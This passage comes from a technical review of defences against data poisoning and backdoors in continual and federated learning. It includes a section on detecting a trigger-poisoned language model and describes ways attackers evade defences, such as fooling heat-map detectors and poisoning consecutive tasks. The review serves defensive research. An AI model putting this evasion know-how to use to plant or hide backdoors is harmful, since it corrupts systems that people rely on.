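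The detector also can't distinguish harm from novelty. A clean task that differs sharply from the reference task may move the network as far as a blurred one, and a poisoned task that moves it very little will pass. Pawlak and colleagues did not test backdoors, which are likely to be harder to detect this way. If 1% of the images carry a trigger, they contribute only 1% of the averaged activations. Attacks such as P-Trojan and BadGCL, which align the trigger's gradient with that of clean data, may be even harder to detect.

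### Comparing neighbouring tasks

If a poisoned task goes undetected, the next clean task pulls the model back, and this correction can itself look like an attack. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan, offers a solution called task-to-task verification.

A model with one weight shows how it works. Suppose each task pulls the weight $w$ towards its own value $y_t$, while the penalty on changes holds it near its old value:

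$$w_t = c\,w_{t-1} + (1-c)\,y_t$$

Here $c$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the hold. In this case, the score that Hu and Duan use reduces to

$$\frac{\left|(w_t - w_{t-1}) - c\,(w_{t-1} - w_{t-2})\right|}{1-c} = |y_t - y_{t-1}|$$

Everything before the last two tasks cancels out, and what remains is the difference between what those two tasks teach.

Let $c = 0.5$, and suppose that clean tasks pull the weight towards 0 and one poisoned task pulls it towards 10. The weight moves from 0 to 5 during the poisoned task, then to 2.5 and 1.25 during the next two clean tasks. The updates have sizes 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so both clean tasks look suspicious. The scores for the three tasks are 10, 10 and 0, so the score is back to normal by the second clean task, although the weight is still 1.25.

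An alarm goes off when the score far exceeds its recent average, so the owner doesn't need a reference task known to be clean. A high score doesn't show which of the two tasks was poisoned, so the owner discards both.

Hu and Duan split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten at random. The method flagged all ten on both benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, the model's accuracy under attack stayed steady enough that an owner monitoring it would have seen nothing wrong. After the flagged tasks were discarded, accuracy remained close to that of a model never attacked. Ten separate alarms discard 20 tasks, ten of them clean. Losing the clean tasks does little harm when tasks overlap heavily, but a learner that meets each class only once would lose the classes in them.

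For linear regression with poisoned labels, Hu and Duan also prove that the model's error shrinks to zero as the tasks go on, provided that the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed. The limit on the error is proportional to

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\,T}$$

where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks, $T$ the number of all tasks, and $\epsilon$ the accepted chance of any false alarm over the whole run. Making false alarms ten times less likely raises this limit tenfold, because a higher threshold lets larger attacks through. The method is also useless when most tasks are poisoned, since it would discard nearly everything. Both the proof and the experiments concern attacks on accuracy, not triggers.

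### Inspecting inputs after training

A trigger does nothing until it appears in an input, so the owner has another chance to catch it while the model is in use. SentiNet, a detector for images, uses a heat map to find the region that drives the model's answer and pastes that region onto other images. If they all get the same answer, the region probably contains a trigger. I-BAU repairs the model instead of checking inputs. It searches for small image changes that cause errors, then adjusts the weights so that those changes no longer cause them.

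Guo and colleagues tested SentiNet and I-BAU against their latent task backdoor in a ResNet18 that learned split CIFAR-10 with Learning without Forgetting. SentiNet lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 89.5% and ordinary accuracy from 83% to 81%. I-BAU lowered the success rate to 88% and accuracy to 79%. Both defences lowered accuracy more than they lowered the attack's success rate.

However, the attacker had prepared for each defence. Against SentiNet, the attacker added a term to the training loss that kept the heat map of a triggered image similar to that of a clean one. Against I-BAU, the attacker first ran another defence to find the pattern it would identify as the trigger, then trained the model to classify images with that pattern correctly. Someone who only supplies images can't add terms to the loss. Guo and colleagues' heat maps show that ordinary backdoors draw the model's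 attention to the patch for as long as they work, and SentiNet looks for this effect. Their test therefore doesn't show how well the two defences work against weaker attackers.

The result for language models looks much better. Cui and colleagues applied BadActs, a detector based on a model's internal activations, to a 1.5-billion-parameter model poisoned with P-Trojan. BadActs flagged 99% of triggered prompts and 10% of clean ones. The paper describes no attempt by the attacker to evade detection, so the 99% may be optimistic.

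The false alarms are the larger problem. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, then out of 100,000 prompts, BadActs would flag 99 of the 100 triggered ones and 9,990 of the clean ones. About 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1%.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does with flagged prompts. Refusing them all would turn away a tenth of honest users. Passing them to a second model without the backdoor would require only some extra computing and perhaps make the answers slightly worse.

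### A second model for suspicious answers

*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence based on a second model. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. The server can't inspect the data, and some clients may be malicious.

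Wang and colleagues found that filters that work in a single round fail over many rounds, an effect they call "backdoor leakage". A filter that removes 95% of poisoned updates lets through as much poison in 20 rounds as would get through in one round without a filter. With 3% of clients malicious, the attack's success rate eventually approached 100% under every earlier defence they tested. Repeated attempts can also defeat checks on whole tasks. If each poisoned task has an 80% chance of being detected, independently of the others, an attacker who sends five has a 67% chance of getting at least one through.

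Their solution, shadow learning, also relies on how fast a model learns a backdoor. With 3% of clients malicious, the model reached 99% accuracy on handwritten digits while the trigger still worked at most 1% of the time. With 25%, the model learned the backdoor first. Shadow learning therefore filters out suspected clients to lower the malicious share, then stops training early:

1. A main model trains continuously on updates from all clients and acquires the backdoor.
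2. A second, "shadow" model trains from scratch on the filtered updates and stops as soon as it has learned the label the attacker is thought to want.
3. The main model classifies each new input. If it gives that label, the shadow model makes the final decision.
4. When the data for that label change, the server trains a new shadow model.

The table shows the attack's success rate (in %) for different shares of malicious clients. The earlier defence is the best of nine in each column.

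| Data | Defence | 15% malicious | 25% | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Best earlier defence | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| | Shadow learning | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best earlier defence | 76 | 87 | 89 | 89 |
| | Shadow learning | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.7 | 18.7 |
| Digits, clients with differing data | Shadow learning | 3.1 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 11.1 |

The server doesn't have to know the attacker's label exactly. The attack's success rate stayed near zero even when the server could rule out only one of the ten possible labels. The server does need some information about each client's data, such as the average features of examples with the suspected label. When clients with differing data sent only one average over all their examples, the attack succeeded 57% to 74% of the time, because honest clients also looked unusual.

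Wang and colleagues point out that their setting differs from continual learning because their model has to do well on current data, not remember old data. The journal version is accordingly titled *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2023). The difference matters for false memories because, if the attacker's label belongs to an old class whose data are gone, a shadow model trained from scratch has no examples of that class to learn from.

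*Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a later federated defence, also addresses the weakness of using filters alone, by combining them with methods that remove a backdoor from the model. Filters catch clients whose updates deviate strongly from the rest, while removal works better against small deviations. Attackers with full information broke earlier defences with one to four malicious clients out of 20. The paper does not deal with continual learning specifically.

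## Training methods that resist or repair poisoning

If a poisoned task gets past the checks, the owner needs a training method that keeps the model from learning the false association, or a way to remove it later. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on clean data. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) explains that this works mainly through catastrophic forgetting. Continual learners suppress that forgetting, and the paper uses continual-learning techniques to build backdoors that resist fine-tuning.

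The owner can switch the protection off during the repair. But fine-tuning could then make the model worse at every earlier task, and the owner may no longer have the data to retrain it on those tasks.

### Removing a backdoor and nothing else

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe a poisoned model's history as three tasks in sequence: the clean task, the backdoor, and an unlearning task meant to remove the backdoor. Removal is complete if the trigger no longer works and the model is as accurate on ordinary inputs as one that never had a backdoor. They argue that the unlearning task must act on the same features as the backdoor without affecting those of the clean task.

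The earlier two-weight example for P-Trojan shows how these conditions can conflict. The clean task's gradient was (1, 0) and the backdoor's was (0.6, 0.8), a cosine of 0.6. Moving the weights by 0.1 along the backdoor's gradient raises the backdoor loss by about 0.1 and the clean loss by about 0.06. Moving them by 0.1 along (0, 1) instead raises the backdoor loss by 0.08 and barely affects the clean loss. If the cosine were 0.95, this second step would raise the backdoor loss by only 0.03, so an attacker who aligns the two gradients makes the backdoor slower to remove.

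The owner has to know the clean gradient for every task the model should keep in order to find a safe direction. Zhu and colleagues assume the owner has a small clean dataset, but a continual learner may have clean data only for its latest task.

Their method builds on adversarial training, which solves

$$\min_\theta \Big[\, L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \max_{\delta}\, L(X+\delta,\; Y;\; \theta) \Big]$$

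As in I-BAU, the inner step finds image changes $\delta$ that cause errors, and the outer step trains the model to give the true labels $Y$ despite those changes. Ordinary adversarial training uses any change that causes errors, and it often lowers accuracy. Zhu and colleagues instead look for changes that resemble the backdoor's effect and preserve the main content of the image.

They also show that many repairs leave part of the backdoor in place. They took models that three earlier methods had repaired and fine-tuned them briefly on data with a few poisoned examples. The attack's success rate rose above 80% in most cases, while models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same fine-tuning. The rate stayed low for models repaired with the new method.

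This matters more for a continual learner than for a model trained once, because every new task gives an attacker a chance to add those few examples. However, Zhu and colleagues designed their repair for downloaded pretrained models. Their results don't show how well it works when the clean data cover only some of what the model knows.

### A decoy stronger than the trigger

Umer's defence, Adversary Aware Continual Learning, leaves the poisoned images in the training data. The model's owner chooses a random, clearly visible pattern and adds decoy images that carry it. The model learns a strong response to this pattern, and that response is meant to overpower its response to the attacker's faint pattern. The aim is to classify triggered images correctly instead of finding and discarding them.

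This works only if the visible pattern steers the model towards the correct class, so the decoy images presumably keep their true labels. The pattern can outweigh the trigger only in an image that contains both, so the owner would presumably have to add it to every image the model receives in use, which would somewhat reduce image quality.

The owner can use the defence without knowing which task or class the attacker is targeting, or the trigger's shape, size or position. The defence also doesn't depend on a particular continual-learning method. Umer reports that it considerably improved robustness for generative and stored replay on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

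The defence assumes that the attacker's pattern is weak because people can't see it, but an invisible pattern can still be a strong signal to a network, as Umer and Polikar's faint frame probably was. A decoy has to be a strong signal to the network, so its size probably matters as much as its contrast.

An attacker who knows about the decoy could also use a visible trigger, since in many systems nobody looks at the images before the model classifies them. Such a trigger could influence the model as strongly as the decoy does.

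### A separate module for each task

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, by Keyu Lin, Fei Ye and colleagues, combines filtering with a design that gives each task its own parameters. It works as follows:

1. A large pretrained image network with about 86 million parameters turns each image into a list of features. This network stays frozen throughout.
2. When a task arrives, the learner sets aside every image whose label isn't one of that task's classes. It then divides the images of each class into two groups by their features, keeps the more varied group and sets the more uniform one aside, because a shared trigger may make images resemble each other. If the groups are similar in size, it usually keeps the whole class.
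3. The learner adds a small module for the task, with about 0.5 million parameters, and trains it for five passes over the images it kept.
4. The modules give new labels to the images set aside. An image goes back into the training data if it is close enough to the average for its new class.
5. The new module trains for one more pass on the combined data and then freezes.
6. In use, the learner compares each input's features with the stored averages of all classes and picks the module that learned the closest class.

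The fourth step, which Lin and colleagues call selective recovery, measures closeness by comparing gradients. For the classifier weights of the new label, the gradient is

$$\nabla = (p - 1)\,h$$

where $h$ is the list of features that the classifier receives and $p$ is the probability it gives to that label. Since $p-1$ is negative for both the image and the class average, their gradients point the same way exactly when their features do. The test therefore amounts to comparing features, although the paper presents it as a separate source of evidence.

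If a recovered image carries a trigger but its new label is correct, training on it teaches the model to ignore the trigger. If the new label is wrong, recovering the image puts poisoned data back into the training set. On CIFAR-10, loosening the acceptance threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 raised the attack's success rate from 0.02% to 2.7%.

Lin and colleagues tested three attacks that each poisoned 5% of every task: BadNets, a version of the latent task backdoor, and an anchor-based attack. The anchor-based attack blends a trigger pattern into images and trains the model to give those images features close to those of the target class. The table shows final accuracy on clean images and the attack's success rate, both in percent. Without poisoning, GEM, the forerunner of A-GEM, was the most accurate of the eleven comparison methods.

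| Benchmark | Attack | New method | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | None | 99.3 / – | 95.9 / – |
| | BadNets | 99.1 / 0.4 | 93.7 / 47.2 |
| | Latent task | 99.0 / 0.3 | 94.1 / 18.2 |
| | Anchor-based | 99.2 / 0.5 | 95.7 / 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | None | 93.2 / – | 75.9 / – |
| | BadNets | 90.9 / 0.1 | 75.3 / 2.5 |
| | Latent task | 92.2 / 0.1 | 73.5 / 14.5 |
| | Anchor-based | 91.5 / 0.5 | 75.3 / 1.9 |
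| Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks | None | 93.5 / – | 82.4 / – |
| | BadNets | 91.2 / 0.2 | 81.3 / 2.9 |
| | Latent task | 92.1 / 1.2 | 67.6 / 20.3 |
| | Anchor-based | 91.8 / 0.5 | 81.3 / 3.6 |

Poisoning lowered the new method's accuracy by at most 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by between 1 and 2.3 points on the other two benchmarks. The extra modules enlarged the model from 86.2 to 91.1 million parameters, or about 6%. Each new task adds more parameters, so a hundred tasks would add about 50 million.

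A test on CIFAR-100 with BadNets, averaged over three runs, showed that the separate modules prevent forgetting and the filtering keeps the backdoor out. With separate modules but no filtering or recovery, accuracy was 89.9%, but the attack succeeded 27.5% of the time. Using filtering and recovery without separate modules cut the attack's success rate to 0.1%, but accuracy was just 35.0%.

Recovery made no clear difference when the learner chose modules by distance to the class averages. Accuracy was 91.4% without recovery and 91.2% with it, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. In another experiment, the learner chose modules by their confidence scores, and recovery raised accuracy from 62% to 91%. The different selection method may explain why recovery helped there.

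### What the filter may have been catching

The test was probably easier for the filter than the results suggest. In the one CIFAR-10 experiment where Lin and colleagues state the attacker's label, it was class 0, which belongs to the first task. If they used the same target class throughout, every mislabelled image in the later tasks had a label from outside its task. The filter's second step removes such images by their labels, without looking for a trigger. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a label from the current task.

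The first task is therefore the real test of grouping by features, and the method seems to have worked there. On CIFAR-100, an average success rate of 0.07% over ten tasks means at most 0.7% in any one task, including the first. But all three attacks used false labels, so the poisoned images differed from the rest of their class in content as well as in the trigger. A car labelled "aeroplane" stands out among aeroplanes even without a trigger patch. Clean-label attacks, such as Nguyen and colleagues' backdoor with 25 altered images, don't create this mismatch for the filter to detect.

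Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Such an attacker could use varied images for the poison. If the poisoned group is more varied than the clean one, the filter keeps the poisoned images and sets the clean ones aside.

The comparison with other methods is also unreliable. The new method made six passes over each task's data, while the training settings specify one pass for the others. A simple fine-tuning defence scored 39% on clean CIFAR-100 data and 74% to 77% on poisoned data, which makes little sense. Another method has the same accuracy and success rate, to two decimal places, for different attacks on two datasets. The main table reports one run per result.

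Lin and colleagues note that freezing a module can make a backdoor inside it hard to remove, because later tasks never change it. But an owner who learns which task was poisoned could delete that task's module and class averages without changing the others, a repair the paper did not test. The model would lose only that task's classes, even if many clean tasks had followed. This wouldn't help if the backdoor was in the pretrained network, which all the modules share.

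### Choosing the penalty as a game

Pawlak and colleagues observed in 2025 that the only defences designed for poisoned continual learners addressed backdoors. Hu and Duan's *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* instead covers attacks on overall accuracy. It treats each task as a move in a zero-sum game between the model's owner, who tries to minimise error on all tasks so far, and an attacker, who tries to maximise it. The owner chooses how strongly to penalise weight changes in each direction, and the attacker chooses how to alter the data within a budget $M$.

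The table shows when the owner can guarantee that the error falls to the lowest possible level as the number of tasks, $T$, grows. Its first row gives the limit on penalties described earlier.

| Tasks poisoned | Size of each change | Consistent shift in the data? | Guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Limited | Yes | No |
| A fixed share | Unlimited | Yes or no | No |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes, with task-to-task verification |
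| A fixed share | Limited | No | Yes, with a suitable penalty |

"Limited" here means that the budget per task grows more slowly than $T$.

A model with one weight is enough to prove the negative results. Let $m_t$ be the average error of the weight after task $t$, and let $c_t$ be the strength with which the penalty holds the weight in place. If the attacker shifts the labels of every task by $\Delta$, then

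$$m_T = \Delta + (m_0 - \Delta)\,c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T$$

Suppose the weight starts 4 below its true value and the attacker's shift is 1. With $c_t = 0.5$, the product is about 0.001 after ten tasks, and the weight ends up almost exactly 1 too high. If the owner limits the attack by holding the weight so firmly that the product never falls below 0.8, most of the original error remains, and the weight stays at least 3 too low.

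In this proof, the attacker poisons every task, which counts as a fixed share but is an extreme case. If all the data carry the same shift, no learning method could discover the truth. The proof doesn't show that an attacker who poisons, say, a tenth of the tasks can't be stopped, because an owner could then compare tasks and reject the minority.

Random noise without a consistent shift is easier to resist because it averages out. Averaging over $T$ tasks divides the noise variance by at most $T$. An attacker can cancel this benefit only by making the variance of each task's noise grow in proportion to $T$, as in the second row of the table.

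### Slowing down where noise does most harm

The suitable penalty in the last row is what Hu and Duan call the robust feature defence. It rests on the fact that a task's data reveal more about some directions in weight space than others. Let $\gamma_j$ measure how much they reveal about direction $j$. If the attacker spends the whole budget on that direction, the added error is

$$\frac{(1-c_j)^2\,M}{\gamma_j}$$

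Suppose $\gamma$ is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the model moves halfway to the new data in both. The attacker can add an error of $0.0025M$ in the first direction or $0.25M$ in the second, and will choose the second. If the owner tightens the penalty in the second direction so that the model moves only 5% of the way, the two errors become equal and the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over the other. However, the model also learns much more slowly in the second direction.

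The best defence balances this drawback against the attack and equalises the harm over a "protected set" of sensitive directions. The owner needs estimates of the ordinary noise and the attacker's budget to calculate this defence.

In the long run, the error caused by the attack under an ordinary EWC-type penalty is at most about

$$\frac{M}{T\,\gamma_{\min}}$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ belongs to the direction that the data reveal least about. Hu and Duan's limit for the new defence, where $k$ is the number of protected directions and $\sigma^2$ the ordinary noise variance, is

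$$\frac{M + k\sigma^2}{T\,\big(\sum_j f_j \sqrt{\gamma_j}\big)^2}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of the protected directions' remaining error that lies in direction $j$. Both limits fall in proportion to $1/T$, but the second depends on an average over directions instead of the worst one. If the two directions in the example had equal shares, the sum would be 5.5 and its square about 30, so the attack would do roughly one-thirtieth as much harm.

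That advantage seems to be temporary. In Hu and Duan's solution, the error in each protected direction is multiplied after every task by

$$1 - \sqrt{z\,\gamma_j}$$

with the same $z$ for all of them. The error therefore shrinks faster where $\gamma_j$ is larger, and in time almost all of what remains lies in the direction with $\gamma_{\min}$. The sum then approaches $\sqrt{\gamma_{\min}}$, and the attack term $M/(T\gamma_{\min})$ is the same as before. The theorem assumes that the protected set stays fixed, which is hard to reconcile with this when the $\gamma_j$ differ. Faster progress in the early tasks is still useful, and Hu and Duan's simulation of ten tasks with eight weights did show it.

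### How far the theory reaches

The guarantees hold for linear regression in which every clean task has the same true weights and the attacker alters only labels. The formula for the best penalty also requires that the same directions describe the data of every task. Hu and Duan argue that the results carry over approximately to large networks whose weights change little, and to learners that train only a final linear layer on top of a frozen network.

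The CIFAR-100 experiments use a learner of the second kind. Each of the 100 tasks is a random sample of the training images, so all tasks draw on the same classes and the model avoids the main difficulty of class-incremental learning. The new penalty reduced the damage when the attacker added noise to every task.

In the same tests, iCaRL, which replays stored examples, did better than EWC when the attacker shifted ten of 100 tasks. Hu and Duan attribute this to the clean stored examples. iCaRL did much worse than EWC when every task was noisy, which they attribute to iCaRL's lack of a penalty, though its stored examples may also have been noisy in that case.

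The attack on ten tasks added 10 to each of an image's 768 features, so a simple check on average feature values might also have caught it. It also altered the inputs, while the proof covers only labels.

A more careful attacker could evade task-to-task verification by poisoning consecutive tasks identically, because neighbouring tasks with the same shift get a low score. As written, the published procedure also leaves the first task after a rollback unchecked, because the score needs two saved updates. If an attacker poisons tasks 5, 6 and 7 identically, the owner discards tasks 4 and 5, accepts 6 unchecked, and finds nothing wrong with 7. When the clean task 8 arrives, the owner discards 7 and 8, but 6 remains in the model. Longer runs of poisoned tasks would leave more poison behind. The theorem does not exclude consecutive attacks, so the procedure needs a test against them. Poisoning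 ten tasks chosen at random from 100 would rarely provide that test, because the ten rarely include three in a row.

### How the defences compare

The table compares the methods by what they cover and what they demand of the owner.

| Defence | Attack covered | What the owner needs | Main cost | An attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible decoy | Faint triggers | A replay-based learner, in the tests so far | Decoy images in training | Could use a visible trigger |
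| Filtering with separate modules | Triggers with false labels, in 5% of each task | A clean pretrained network and the task's list of classes | 0.5 million parameters per task, extra training | Not tested |
| Task-to-task verification | A few attacks on accuracy, of any size | Recent models and their curvature | Two tasks per alarm | Could repeat the same shift |
| Robust feature penalty | Frequent noise of limited size | Estimates of noise and of the attacker's budget | Slower learning in sensitive directions | Built into the game |

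None of these methods needs images from earlier tasks beyond those a replay method already stores, but the saved curvature can be large. The final layer in the CIFAR-100 experiment has about 77,000 weights, so saving its full curvature for three tasks would take about 18 billion numbers. Keeping only the diagonal entries, as Hu and Duan did for their network on CIFAR-10, reduces this to a few numbers per weight.

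Only the robust feature penalty is designed for an informed attacker. This attacker knows the model's current weights and the task's data, and chooses the noise that does the most damage against the penalty in use. But the attacker aims to lower accuracy, so the method doesn't model triggers that leave accuracy unchanged. The decoy and the separate modules were tested against triggers but not against erasure attacks.

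The separate modules may well resist erasure too, since later tasks can't change the weights that earlier tasks use. The weak point would be the choice of module, because an attacker could make a new class's average resemble an old class's. The model could then send ordinary images of the old class to the wrong module and misclassify them, even though its knowledge of that class was intact.
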